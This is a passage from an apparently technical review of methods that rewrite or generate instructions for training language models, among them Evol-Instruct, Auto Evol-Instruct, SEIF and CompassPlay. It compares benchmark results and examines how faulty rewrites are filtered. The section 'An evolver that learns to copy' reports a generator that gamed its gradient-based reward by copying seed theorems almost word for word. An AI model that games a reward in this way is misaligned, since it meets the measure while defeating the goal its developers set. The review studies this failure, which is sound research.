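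Ye and colleagues compared EvoTD with Evol-Instruct, using about 6,000 training tasks for each. The scores are averages over two programming tests and three sets of competition problems.

| Student | No added training | Evol-Instruct | EvoTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning mode | 39.1 | 41.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.6 | 24.5 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 28.5 | 30.6 | 34.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.2 | 11.8 | 15.5 |
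| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.0 | 20.4 | 22.2 |

EvoTD did better with every student. It also discarded 36 per cent of candidate tasks, compared with 63 per cent for Evol-Instruct. About 33 per cent of its skill combinations were unique, compared with 24 per cent for Evol-Instruct. For Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, writing and filtering the tasks took about 14 per cent of the total running time, and the calls to o4-mini cost about $100 per round.

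Crossover explains only part of the lead over Evol-Instruct. Removing it lowered Qwen3-4B's average in reasoning mode from 45.2 to 44.4, and removing mutation instead lowered it to 43.9. Most of the lead remained in both cases. The starting tasks for each skill may matter just as much. Mutation also made tasks modestly harder, lowering the student's success rate from 56.7 to 51.4 per cent.

Ye and colleagues argue that Evol-Instruct made the student's solutions less varied. They cite a fall in the student's average score with eight attempts per problem, from 55.1 to 54.2. But the fall comes almost entirely from one programming test, where the score dropped from 68.3 to 54.8. On the other four tests, the score rose or barely changed, so this is weak evidence of a general loss of variety.

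### Topics outside the tag list

All these methods can find gaps only among topics that have already been named. Wang and colleagues took Tag-Evol's tags entirely from the seed data, so if none of the seeds involves translation, there is no translation tag to inject. In the example with four tags, adding the debt question brings pair coverage to 100 per cent, even though the dataset contains nothing about translation. Wang and colleagues suggest adding tags from other sources in future.

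EvoTD has the same limit, since Ye and colleagues extract the skills once and never add to them. When they removed half of the 56 skills, the average score for Qwen3-4B after one round fell from 42.3 to 41.2. They also checked the full list against the categories on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and found that every skill matched one. This shows that the skills are real, but several Codeforces categories, including probabilities and graph matchings, have no matching skill, so crossover does not target them.

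One way around the limits of the seed data is to write instructions from ordinary text. Li, Lu and Zhao (2025), in *SELF-FOVEATE*, have a model pick out details in a document and write a question for each. The model also combines details from different parts of the text into harder questions, and turns passages with figurative language into instructions. On Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD reading test, the questions scored 0.665 on a measure of varied wording, compared with 0.593 for the best of three other methods. The range of topics then depends on the source text instead of the seeds. For example, questions written from another of their collections, Wikipedia articles about films, will mostly be about films.

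A system can also find a gap without being able to fill it well. EvoTD checks its answers by running code, and Ye and colleagues note that open-ended tasks would need another kind of check, such as a model judge. A pipeline could easily detect that its data has no instructions about tenancy law, but it would still need a teacher that can answer them correctly.

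## Can a model work out the rewriting rules itself?

A language model can work out useful rewriting rules. In mathematics and code, students trained with its rules have outperformed students trained with the rules people wrote for Evol-Instruct. Finding out which rules help the student most is much harder. Measuring that directly means training a student on the data from every candidate, so most systems optimise a measure that takes less compute, such as how often rewrites fail or how often the student gets them wrong.

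### How Auto Evol-Instruct improves its own prompt

Developers who take Evol-Instruct to a new field usually have to write new rules, as Luo and colleagues did for code. Zeng and colleagues built Auto Evol-Instruct to automate this work. They state the goal as:

e* = argmax_e Q(X_e)

Here X is the seed data and e is an evolving method, the prompt that tells the evolver how to rewrite. X_e is the data that e produces from X, and Q(X_e) is the performance of a student trained on that data. The best method, e*, is the one whose data trains the best-performing student.

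The search starts from a general prompt with no rules for any particular field. The evolver first lists ways to make the given instruction more complex, which might include a memory limit for a programming task or a rhyme scheme for a poem. It then plans how to combine several of these methods and carries out the plan, adding only 10 to 20 words. It reviews the result and corrects anything unreasonable.

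A second model, the optimiser, then revises this prompt in up to 10 steps. Each step works as follows:

1. The evolver uses the current prompt to rewrite a random batch of 10 instructions, several times over.
2. The optimiser reads each chain of rewrites and lists the ones that went wrong, with reasons. It may notice, for example, that a rewrite has solved the equation instead of making it harder.
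3. The optimiser revises the prompt to prevent these faults. It repeats the analysis and revision m times (5 by default) with some randomness, which gives m candidate prompts.
4. The evolver tries each candidate on 50 held-out instructions and answers the results. The candidate with the lowest failure rate becomes the new prompt.

The search ends early if the failure rate stops falling. The evolver then applies the final prompt to the whole dataset.

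### Failure rate as a substitute for student performance

Auto Evol-Instruct runs this search without a student, replacing Q with the failure rate (the number of failed rewrites divided by 50). It detects failures with simple rules that check the answer for certain phrases, such as a request for missing information.

A low failure rate is necessary for good data, but it doesn't guarantee that the rewrites are harder. If the evolver copied every instruction word for word, the answers would look normal and the failure rate would be close to zero. The optimiser's instructions require each revision to raise complexity at least as much as the previous prompt did, but the method chooses between candidates by their failure rate, which doesn't measure complexity.

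The failure rate is also imprecise. Four failures in 50 is 8 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 50), or about 4 percentage points. The difference between a candidate with two failures and one with four could easily be due to chance.

Choosing the best of five makes this worse. If all five candidates have a true failure rate of 8 per cent and their results are independent, at least one will show two or fewer failures in 50 instructions about 72 per cent of the time. In practice the candidates share the same 50 instructions, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer, but the search also reuses those instructions at every step. By the tenth step it may have tried 50 prompts on them, and some of the apparent improvement may not carry over to other instructions.

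In one of the published examples, the rewritten problem is hardly more difficult than the original, yet it would count as a success under the failure rate. The seed is a problem from GSM8K in which Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of the nine cost $1.50 each, and the other five cost $5.50 more each. After two steps of optimisation, the evolver writes that Henry took the pills "over a two-week period" and that the others cost $7.00 each. The solver now has to know how many days there are in two weeks, but no longer has to add $5.50 to $1.50. The new version would pass because it is clear and has a correct answer, $574.

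### Results against hand-written rules

Zeng and colleagues reran Evol-Instruct as a baseline, with the same seeds and evolver as their own method. The seeds were 10,000 ShareGPT conversations for chat, about 7,000 GSM8K training problems for mathematics, and 20,000 Code Alpaca tasks for code. Both methods rewrote the seeds once, so the evolved datasets were about the same size as the seed data. The smaller students were Mistral-7B and, for code, CodeLlama-13B-Python, and the larger ones were Mixtral-8x7B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B.

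| Students | Training data | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Seed data | 6.88 | 84.08 | 56.90 | 57.90 |
| Smaller | Evol-Instruct | 6.80 | 86.67 | 63.15 | 61.59 |
| Smaller | Auto Evol-Instruct | 7.51 | 84.41 | 70.74 | 65.85 |
| Larger | Seed data | 7.65 | 87.98 | 70.60 | 72.00 |
| Larger | Evol-Instruct | 7.76 | 89.50 | 79.15 | 73.20 |
| Larger | Auto Evol-Instruct | 8.09 | 91.37 | 82.49 | 77.40 |

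Auto Evol-Instruct's largest gain over Evol-Instruct was in mathematics. Mistral-7B solved about 100 more GSM8K problems after training on Auto Evol-Instruct's data than after training on Evol-Instruct's. In code, each of the two student models solved seven more HumanEval problems with Auto Evol-Instruct's data. In chat, Mistral-7B scored 0.71 points higher on MT-Bench with that data, but 2.26 points lower on AlpacaEval.

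The gains over the seed data are harder to interpret because, as with WizardMath, the answers changed as well as the questions. The comparison with Evol-Instruct is fairer in this respect. But Evol-Instruct normally applies one operation per round, while Auto Evol-Instruct's starting prompt plans several at once, so comparing them after a single round may favor Auto Evol-Instruct. However, in another experiment on GSM8K, one round of Auto Evol-Instruct's data trained a better student than two rounds of Evol-Instruct's data combined.

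The conference version of the paper has the same main results as Zeng and colleagues' preprint. In both versions, it is unclear which model was the evolver in the code experiment, because a table lists GPT-4 and the appendix lists GPT-3.5. The conference version adds a test of knowledge and common sense, in which the trained Mistral-7B averaged 63.2, compared with 60.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, so training on evolved chat data did not seem to damage the student's general abilities.

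The search adds 6,120 calls to the models, whatever the size of the dataset. Zeng and colleagues estimate that this raises the number of calls above Evol-Instruct's by 6 per cent for the ShareGPT data and by 44 per cent for the much smaller GSM8K set. Most of the added calls are probably used to measure failure rates, because each step tries five prompts on 50 instructions, with one call to rewrite each instruction and one to answer it, which takes 500 calls.

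### How much does the optimisation add?

Zeng and colleagues also tested the starting prompt without optimisation. They used GPT-3.5 as the evolver and took the chat seeds from Alpaca.

| Training data | MT-Bench | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 5.95 | 56.9 | 57.9 |
| Evol-Instruct | 6.31 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Starting prompt, not optimised | 6.60 | 62.7 | 62.2 |
| Auto Evol-Instruct | 6.71 | 64.4 | 64.0 |

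The starting prompt alone beat Evol-Instruct on all three tests and provided between 70 and 86 per cent of the total gain over the seed data. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the evolver choose its own rules for each instruction. Optimising the prompt added three problems on HumanEval and 1.7 points on GSM8K, where a score near 64 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. These differences all go the same way, but each is small enough to be partly chance.

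The number of candidates per step also mattered. With one candidate, the GSM8K score was 62.7, the same as with no optimisation, and with nine it rose to 65.0. Revising the prompt seems to have helped only when the system could choose between several revisions.

People write the starting prompt, and its wording affects the results. When Zeng and colleagues replaced it with little more than a request for a more complex version, the GSM8K score was 59.4 before optimisation and 62.7 after. Optimisation thus raised the bare prompt to the level where the careful one had started.

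A stronger evolver helped the automatic method much more than the hand-written one. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the GSM8K score from 61.4 to 63.2 with Evol-Instruct and from 64.4 to 70.7 with Auto Evol-Instruct. Better answers from GPT-4 should have helped both methods, so they are unlikely to explain all of Auto Evol-Instruct's gain. Perhaps both models follow given rules easily, but GPT-4 is much better at inventing them. However, there is no result for the unoptimised starting prompt with GPT-4, so Auto Evol-Instruct's larger lead could come from that prompt or from the search.

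The method also works without OpenAI's models. The conference version reports a GSM8K score of 73.7 with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, as both evolver and optimiser. That is three points higher than with GPT-4.

### Too much optimisation

Zeng and colleagues tried between 3 and 15 steps on GSM8K. The student's score rose until the twelfth step, then fell sharply. They suggest that superfluous material had built up in the prompt and made it less effective.

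This explanation is plausible because at every step the optimiser looks for faults in a new batch of 10 instructions, and it will tend to add a clause for each fault it finds. A clause that prevents a rare mistake in one batch may be useless or confusing for most other instructions. But the experiment doesn't test this explanation. One test would be to shorten the final prompt and train another student. The search may also have overfitted its prompt to the 50 held-out instructions.

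Either way, choosing the candidate with the fewest detected failures did not prevent the student trained on the resulting data from getting worse. The default limit of 10 steps avoids the problem on GSM8K, but a developer in another field would have to train several students to find the right limit.

### Learning which rewrite to make next

Another approach is to keep Evol-Instruct's six operations and learn what order to apply them in. *TeaMs-RL* (Gu, Knoll and Jin, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, which here is a rule that chooses the next rewriting operation based on the current instruction.

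After each rewrite, a reviewer model judges whether the old and new instructions have the same constraints, depth and breadth, and must reply "Equal" or "Not Equal". The policy gets a reward of 0 for "Equal" and 1 for "Not Equal", so it learns sequences of operations that each change the instruction. If adding a second constraint tends to change little, the policy should learn to deepen the question instead.

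The policy learned from single starting instructions such as "How to cook food". Training took less than an hour on two graphics processors and 896 queries to WizardLM-13B, which is free to use. Gu and colleagues then applied sequences of six operations to Alpaca's instructions, with ChatGPT as evolver and teacher. They placed the in-breadth operation in the middle of each sequence by hand, so the policy did not determine the whole order.

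This produced 17,878 instruction-answer pairs. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on them scored 13 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 4.84 per cent for WizardLM at the same size. It also did better than WizardLM on the multiple-choice tests ARC and HellaSwag.

Gu and colleagues report that TeaMs-RL used 35,756 ChatGPT queries, 5.73 per cent of WizardLM's 624,000. Most of the reduction comes from generating less data. TeaMs-RL used two queries for each training pair, while WizardLM used about two and a half for each of its 250,000 instructions. WizardLM's main model trained on only 70,000 of those instructions, about four times the size of the TeaMs-RL dataset, though Gu and colleagues describe the difference as fourteenfold.

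The result is still notable for such a small dataset, but the policy may not be the reason for it. When Gu and colleagues asked for two examples of flying animals, their model wrote a paragraph on birds and another on insects, while WizardLM named birds and bats in a few lines. Longer answers could explain part of the AlpacaEval lead. Training another student on the same number of instructions, with the operations in random order, would test the policy more directly.

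The reward is also easy to satisfy. An unanswerable instruction earns the same reward as a good one because it differs from its parent, and the student's results don't affect the reward. Another weakness, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge, is that a policy learned from a few starting instructions may not suit all the others.

### Rewarding rewrites that the student fails

More recent systems train the evolver itself and bring the student into its reward. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, train an evolver to add constraints that the current student does not meet. For a seed z and a rewrite x, the evolver's reward is:

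R(z, x) = 1 − A(x, y) if a filter accepts x, and 0 if it does not

Here y is the student's answer and A(x, y) is the share of the constraints in x that y satisfies, according to a model judge. If a rewrite has four constraints and the student meets three, A is 0.75 and the evolver's reward is 0.25. In the next stage the student trains on new rewrites, with A as its reward. The two stages repeat, so the instructions should get harder as the student improves.

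The evolver, student, filter and judge all start from the same model, so the results can't come from a stronger teacher. After three cycles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on IFEval rose from 73.9 to 78.6, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rose from 73.8 to 78.4. When Ren and colleagues left the evolver untrained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached only 75.9, so more than half of its gain depended on training the evolver.

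The reward is highest when the student meets none of the constraints, which also happens when the constraints contradict each other. The system relies on the filter to exclude contradictory instructions. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45 on CFBench, another test of following constraints, two points lower than before any training. The filter agreed with human annotators about 80 per cent of the time, so many faulty instructions probably still got through.

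Improvement nearly stopped after the third cycle, and two more cycles changed the IFEval scores of three student models by at most 0.3 points. Training longest on the first cycle's instructions gave the best overall results, while training for three passes on every cycle's instructions lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score to 75.8. Ren and colleagues think that too much training on late rewrites biases the student towards the patterns in those rewrites.

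*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) rewards a generator for both the difficulty and the quality of its problems. The generator receives a problem that the student has not solved and writes a related one. If the student solves the new problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the generator's reward is (1 − s) multiplied by a score from another model, the guide. The guide gives higher scores to problems that are relevant to the unsolved one and clearly stated, with no redundant premises.

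People still had to work out what the guide should look for. During a long test run, the researchers read generated problems, identified flaws, and changed the guide's prompt to mark down problems with those flaws. Writing rules for Evol-Instruct takes similar work, but the guide's rules describe a good result instead of a way to produce one.

*EvoMCP* (2026) uses the student's failures in more detail. It rewrites tasks for agents, which are models that carry out work with software tools. A planner chooses what the student should practise next, based on which tasks the student failed and how it used its tools. The new tasks may correct a weakness, maintain a strength, or explore a skill for which there is little evidence. The system can change the request, the state of the software that the agent works in, or both, and it updates the program that checks the result accordingly.

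Training a generator to write difficult problems can produce useful data even for a different student. In *QueST* (2025), a generator trained this way wrote programming problems, and a large Qwen3 model answered them. A student trained on 100,000 of these examples beat one trained on 112,000 examples made by having the same Qwen3 model answer 28,000 human-written problems four times each. But the first student probably saw many more distinct problems, so the comparison doesn't show that the problems' difficulty caused the better result.

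### Rewarding data that improves the student

A problem can be difficult without teaching the student anything useful. Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, therefore measured what each example did for the student. They trained the student for one step on a single example and recorded how its loss on a fixed set of reference data changed:

influence = loss before the step − loss after the step

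If the loss falls from 1.200 to 1.198, the influence is +0.002 and the example helped. If the loss rises, the influence is negative. Li and colleagues measured the influence of 10,000 examples, paired instructions that helped with ones that hurt, and used direct preference optimisation to train the generator to favour the helpful ones. The generator wrote new instructions from a few examples, as in Self-Instruct, rather than rewriting existing ones.

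They compared this signal with several others, each time training Llama3-8B on 10,000 examples. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates against the student trained on ordinary Self-Instruct data.

| How the data was made | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, untrained generator | 50.0 | 6.49 |
| Self-Instruct with GPT-4o as generator | 55.0 | 5.92 |
| More examples like those with the highest loss | 52.6 | 6.52 |
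| Training on GPT-4o's ratings of answers | 53.5 | 6.80 |
| Generator trained on influence | 56.8 | 7.09 |

Influence worked best on both tests. It worked better than producing more examples of what the student found hard, which is some evidence that difficulty alone is an incomplete guide. The small trained generator also did better than GPT-4o, a much stronger model that had no information about the student. But the result depends on the reference data. Li and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions, so the generator learned to help the student with requests of that kind. On GSM8K the gain over Self-Instruct was only 1.3 points.

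*Optimsyn* (2026) comes closer to Auto Evol-Instruct's original goal by using a similar measure to tune rubrics, the written criteria that guide a model in producing training data. Its signal is an estimate of how the student's loss on validation data would change if an example were given slightly more weight in training. This signal gave the best average result on six medical and health tests, but signals that take less compute, such as quality scores from a model, also produced students that clearly outperformed the untrained one.

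One training step is a very short test, and lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. SOAR, the system in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026), rewards its generator for measured gains in accuracy. It starts from competition problems that a small Llama model failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes little progress on such problems.

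The generator writes sets of 64 problems with answers. A copy of the student trains on each set for 10 steps and then attempts a sample of the real hard problems. The reward for set X_k is:

R(X_k) = accuracy after training on X_k − accuracy before

The generator receives only this reward, not the hard problems themselves. With 64 test problems, one more correct answer raises accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, so a single measurement is very noisy. Sundaram and colleagues reduce the noise by training several copies of the student on each set and averaging their results. When the average reward over recent steps exceeds one percentage point, later training starts from the improved student.

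Training on the generated problems quadrupled the single-attempt success rate on the hard problems from MATH and doubled it on HARP, another collection of competition problems, though both rates started very low. Sundaram and colleagues found that rewards based on difficulty or similar substitutes were less stable and sometimes led the generator to write nearly the same question repeatedly.

Surprisingly, the generated problems helped even when most of their answers were wrong. Well-formed questions mattered more than correct answers. This seems to conflict with the concern that wrong reference answers are particularly damaging in reinforcement learning. Wrong answers may have done less harm here because the student was learning how to approach problems it could not solve at all, so the finding may not apply to a student that already gets many of them right.

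### Estimating progress without training

Training copies of the student for every reward takes a lot of compute, so *CompassPlay* (2026) uses gradients to estimate the benefit of training on a new problem. A gradient gives the direction in which changing a model's parameters changes its loss on some data fastest. If the gradient for a new problem points the same way as the gradient for a set of reference problems, a small training step on the new problem should also reduce the loss on the reference set. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

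The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programming tasks that it generated itself. The reference set was 32 problems from MATH. The scores below are averages over three coding tests and five mathematics tests.

| Reward for writing tasks | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4 | 50.4 |

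Most of the improvement came without any reward for the task writer. The difficulty reward added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics, while gradient alignment helped in both. The mathematics result is less certain because scores with gradient alignment varied by almost three points between runs. The reference problems were also mathematical, so the reward was partly designed to produce a gain there.

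The researchers also built their own version of SOAR for comparison. It used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, while CompassPlay used 95 for 200 steps and ended with higher accuracy. The comparison includes only one run of SOAR, but that run used more than ten times as many GPU-hours per step.

*Ask to Distill* (2026) uses another method to score new questions without training. The student answers each question, and the teacher model then makes its own predictions at every point in that answer. The reward reflects how much guidance these predictions would give the student. This requires no reference answers, but it measures only the guidance the teacher could offer, without testing whether the student benefits from training on it.

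These signals differ in how directly they measure what a student gains from the data.

| System | What it improves | What it optimises | Role of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Evol-Instruct | Rewriting prompt | Few detected failures | None |
| TeaMs-RL | Order of operations | Changes that a reviewer notices | None |
| SEIF | Evolver | Constraints the student misses | Answers each rewrite |
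| CompassPlay | Generator | Agreement between gradients | Attempts tasks and supplies gradients |
| Montessori-Instruct | Generator | Lower loss on reference data | Trains for one step |
| SOAR | Generator | Higher accuracy on hard problems | Trains for 10 steps |

The signals closest to Q come from systems that write new problems. Of the systems in the table that rewrite existing instructions, SEIF comes closest, but it rewards the student's failures instead of the student's progress.

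### An evolver that learns to copy

Moving from writing new problems to rewriting existing ones adds a difficulty, because an evolver always sees the seed. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) warns that a generator can exploit any learned substitute for the true goal or produce nearly identical outputs. Both happened in CompassPlay's second experiment, on proving theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

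In this experiment, the generator received a seed theorem that the student had already proved and wrote a related one. The reference gradient came from the proof of the seed, so the easiest way to match it was to repeat the seed, and the generator learned to do so. By the 75th round of training, 96 per cent of the eligible theorems were close copies of their seeds, many with only the names changed. With a difficulty reward, the rate fell below 1 per cent.

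The researchers corrected this by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J is the overlap in wording between the new theorem and its seed. A near copy with a cosine of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.08, while a more original theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 gets 0.30. With this change, CompassPlay proved as many theorems as 150 rounds of training with the difficulty reward, using 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours, but each method was run only once.

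A penalty for similar wording may work less well for Evol-Instruct, because its rewrites are supposed to stay close to the original instructions and a few added words can make a task much harder. In the coding experiment, *CompassPlay* avoided the problem by keeping the reference problems out of the generator's prompt. A rewriting system could likewise measure progress on problems that the evolver never sees.

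## How do rewrites fail, and how are the failures caught?

A rewrite can fail by adding nothing, losing information, contradicting itself or creating a problem with no solution. Evol-Instruct and Auto Evol-Instruct look for failures mainly in the teacher model's reply. This works when the reply contains an apology or a request for missing details, but not when it answers a faulty problem as if nothing were wrong. Stronger checks catch more faults but also reject valid problems, especially hard ones.

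### Kinds of failure

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| No added complexity | "Name five fruits" becomes "List five types of fruit". |
| Lost information | A request to classify some objects no longer includes the objects. |
| Contradiction | A restaurant order gives two prices for the same chicken. |
| Answer given away | A question about savings on shoes now contains a figure for the savings. |
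| Changed task | A question about a father's age becomes a statement about a variable X. |
| Copied prompt text | The new instruction contains the label "#Rewritten Prompt#". |
| No solution | A baker has to pack 24 rolls in bags of seven with none left over. |

Changing the task is a failure only for in-depth evolving, since in-breadth evolving is meant to produce a new task. The examples about the objects, the chicken, the shoes and the father's age come from the appendix to Zeng and colleagues' paper on Auto Evol-Instruct. To find typical faults, they rewrote 200 GSM8K problems with their starting prompt and had a model analyse the results. They describe the faults but don't report how common each one was.

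In the classification example, the original instruction is "Classify the provided objects", followed by "dog, cat, ant". The rewrite requires seven categories, from mammals to arachnids, and lists criteria such as habitat, diet and lifespan. But nobody can answer it because it leaves out the three objects to classify.

In the restaurant example, John orders 1,000 kilograms of beef at $8 per pound and twice as much chicken at $3 per kilogram, but the problem then gives the price of chicken as $2 per kilogram. The published analysis attributes this contradiction to the rewrite, but the version printed as the original already contains both prices. That version may be an earlier rewrite, in which case the evolver kept the mistake.

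The rewrite also adds an equation that gives a total of $9,600. The equation converts kilograms to pounds the wrong way round, which puts the beef at $3,600 instead of about $17,600. This makes the beef cheaper than the chicken, although it costs more in the problem. With the correct conversion, the total is about $21,600 or $23,600, depending on the price of chicken.

In the shoe problem, Marcus will spend at most $130 and finds a $120 pair discounted by 30 per cent. He pays $84, which is $46 below his limit. The rewrite drops the question and states that Marcus saved $36.43. Zeng and colleagues list this as a loss of complexity because the text now includes the answer, but that answer is wrong.

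### Rules based on the teacher's reply

Xu and colleagues discard a WizardLM rewrite in any of four situations:

- **No information gain.** ChatGPT compares the old and new instructions and judges that they have the same constraints, depth and breadth.
- **A short apology.** The reply contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which often means that ChatGPT struggled to answer.
- **An empty reply.** The reply consists only of punctuation and stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of".
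- **Leaked prompt text.** The new instruction contains words from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt" or "rewritten prompt".

Auto Evol-Instruct's three rules use only the reply:

- **Stagnant complexity.** The reply begins with a phrase such as "Understood" or "Thank you" and ends with a question mark. This often happens when the rewrite has become a statement and gives the teacher nothing to do.
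- **Insufficient qualification.** The reply begins with "Sure" and ends with a question mark, usually because the teacher needs more details.
- **Loss of key information.** The reply contains a request such as "please provide".

Both sets of rules catch the classification example. The published reply is 25 words long and begins with "I'm sorry", so it falls under WizardLM's rule on short apologies. Its request, "Please provide a list of objects", falls under Auto Evol-Instruct's rule on lost information.

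The restaurant problem would probably pass both sets. The simplest reply works out the equation and answers $9,600, without an apology or a question. Comparing the two instructions wouldn't catch the error either, because the added equation makes them different. The student would then learn a wrong answer to a contradictory problem.

Whether the fault in the shoe problem is caught depends on how the teacher responds. Another of Zeng and colleagues' examples is a request to define "computer vision" that already contains the definition. The teacher replied "That is correct!" and asked whether the user had other questions, which counts as a failure. A similar reply about the shoes would expose the fault, but one that only corrected the savings to $46 would not.

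Persuasive but incorrect solutions are also a common response to flawed problems in research-level mathematics, according to *Soohak* (2026), whose problem set includes some that reviewers had rejected. A rule that searches for apologies will miss these solutions, however capable the teacher is.

The rules can also reject good instructions, because they search for phrases that can appear both when the teacher is having trouble and when it is doing what the user wanted. A request for a short letter of apology will often produce a reply with "sorry" in fewer than 80 words. An email to a supplier may contain "please provide", and a reply to a request for a riddle may begin with "Sure" and end with a question mark.

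The teacher is also more likely to apologise when a task is beyond it, even if the task is valid. Discarding such a task makes sense if the teacher has no useful answer, but the result then depends on the teacher's ability, and a stronger teacher might have answered the same instruction well.

A rule can correctly reject a rewrite but miss its main fault. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the rewritten instruction contradicts itself by requesting the latest headlines "for the world, but only from the United States". The teacher asked which news service to use instead of pointing out the contradiction, and the rule recorded a lack of detail. The original request hadn't named a service either, so the rewrite didn't cause that problem.

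WizardLM lost an estimated 5 per cent of its rewrites, but this includes only the failures these rules detected, so the true failure rate could be much higher.

### Checking the problem itself

When a task's answer is a program, running the code is a much stronger check, but it can't show that the program and the wording describe the same task. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) reports a human audit of 100 families of evolved logic puzzles, each with code that generates and checks its puzzles. Reviewers found 85 usable, including seven with minor issues. The most common fault was a mismatch between wording and code, often because the evolver had changed the description of a well-known problem but kept its old algorithm.

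Proof checkers in formal mathematics have a similar limit. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* used GPT-5 mini to remove unsolvable theorems from its starting data, but instructed it to treat theorems with contradictory premises as solvable. This is correct in formal logic, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A proof checker would therefore accept a proof based on the two conflicting prices of chicken, even though the problem makes no sense as an exercise.

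Comparing several answers can reveal faults without a program. If one attempt at the restaurant problem gives $21,600 and another gives $23,600, the disagreement suggests something is wrong. But if every attempt uses the supplied equation, they will all agree on $9,600, and the comparison won't reveal a fault.

Agreement also depends on the solver's ability. In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) generated 150,000 harder versions of GSM8K and MATH problems and had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each one three times. All three answers matched for about 45,000 problems, and at least two matched for about 90,000. Of the remaining problems, about 60,000, some were probably faulty, but others may have been too hard for the solver.

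A trained model can score a problem before anyone answers it, but WizardMath's instruction reward model combines clarity and difficulty in its score. A separate model that checks only whether a problem is solvable avoids mixing the two. *Unleashing LLM Reasoning Capability via Scalable Question Synthesis from Scratch* (2024) used a small mathematics model this way to remove nonsensical questions.

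Seegmiller and colleagues tested a similar filter and found it unreliable. It rejected more than half of their 150,000 generated problems, but it also rejected 30 per cent of the problems in the MATH test set, including half of those at the highest difficulty level. People wrote the MATH problems for competitions and the answers are known, so nearly all of those MATH rejections must have been mistakes.

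### How well do models recognise a faulty problem?

*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 4,000 model-written questions based on GSM8K and MATH. Half were sound, and the rest were split equally among poor wording, missing conditions, contradictions and unrealistic situations. Trained annotators solved and labelled each question, and reviewers checked the labels, at a cost of about $50,000.

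Guessing would score 50 per cent on this set. The best of 14 models reached about 76 per cent on both the easier and the harder questions. Skill at solving problems didn't guarantee skill at checking them. Qwen2.5-72B scored 72.3 per cent on the easier questions, while the version trained for mathematics scored 68.0.

The accuracy figures hide an important difference between the two kinds of mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model on the easier questions, and its published scores imply that it accepted about 86 per cent of the sound questions and caught about 67 per cent of the faulty ones. Suppose a developer used a judge like this on 1,000 rewrites, of which 100 were faulty:

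| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 900 sound rewrites | 770 | 130 |
| 100 faulty rewrites | 33 | 67 |

The share of faulty problems in the accepted data would fall from 10 to about 4 per cent. But two-thirds of the rejected problems would be sound. If those sound problems were mostly the hardest ones, the filter would remove much of the difficulty that the rewriting had added.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. It also helps to give the judge a solution to check. In *Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an evolver explores a problem by running code, then writes a harder problem with a full solution. One model checks the solution for logical errors, and another checks that the new problem is harder. A sound solution shows that the problem can be solved, which a judge that sees only the problem would have to work out itself.

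The method discards even a valid problem if its proposed solution contains an error. This wastes some good problems but keeps bad solutions out of the training data. The system can try up to 20 times for each seed, so one rejection doesn't necessarily mean losing the seed.

### Failure rates and human audits

Published failure rates are hard to compare because developers count different things as failures. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026), which turns simple questions into research tasks, reports that 37 of 1,000 seeds failed. It counts only technical faults, unsuitable task structures and processes that did not settle within 100 rounds, so a finished task could still contain a false premise.

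At the other extreme, *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline that kept about 13,000 of its evolved instructions, fewer than 10 per cent. It first used code or a model judge to discard instructions whose replies broke the stated constraints. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then used seven prompts to check the rest for faults such as an answer hidden in the instruction. A low retention rate may reflect strict standards or weak replies as well as bad rewriting.

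Guo and colleagues tested five evolvers on 100 seeds, ranging from textbook exercises to olympiad problems, and reported how many attempts failed for each success.

| Evolver | Failed the solvability check | Failed the difficulty check | Total failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 1.10 | 1.56 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.78 | 1.79 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 2.08 | 1.02 | 3.10 |
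| DeepSeek-Chat | 2.65 | 1.46 | 4.11 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.71 | 0.84 | 6.55 |

By these figures, about 39 per cent of Gemini's attempts passed both checks, compared with 13 per cent of Kimi's. Gemini's problems were usually valid but often no harder than the seed, while most of Kimi's failures came from faulty problems or solutions. Each evolver checked its own attempts, so some of the difference could come from one checking more strictly than the other.

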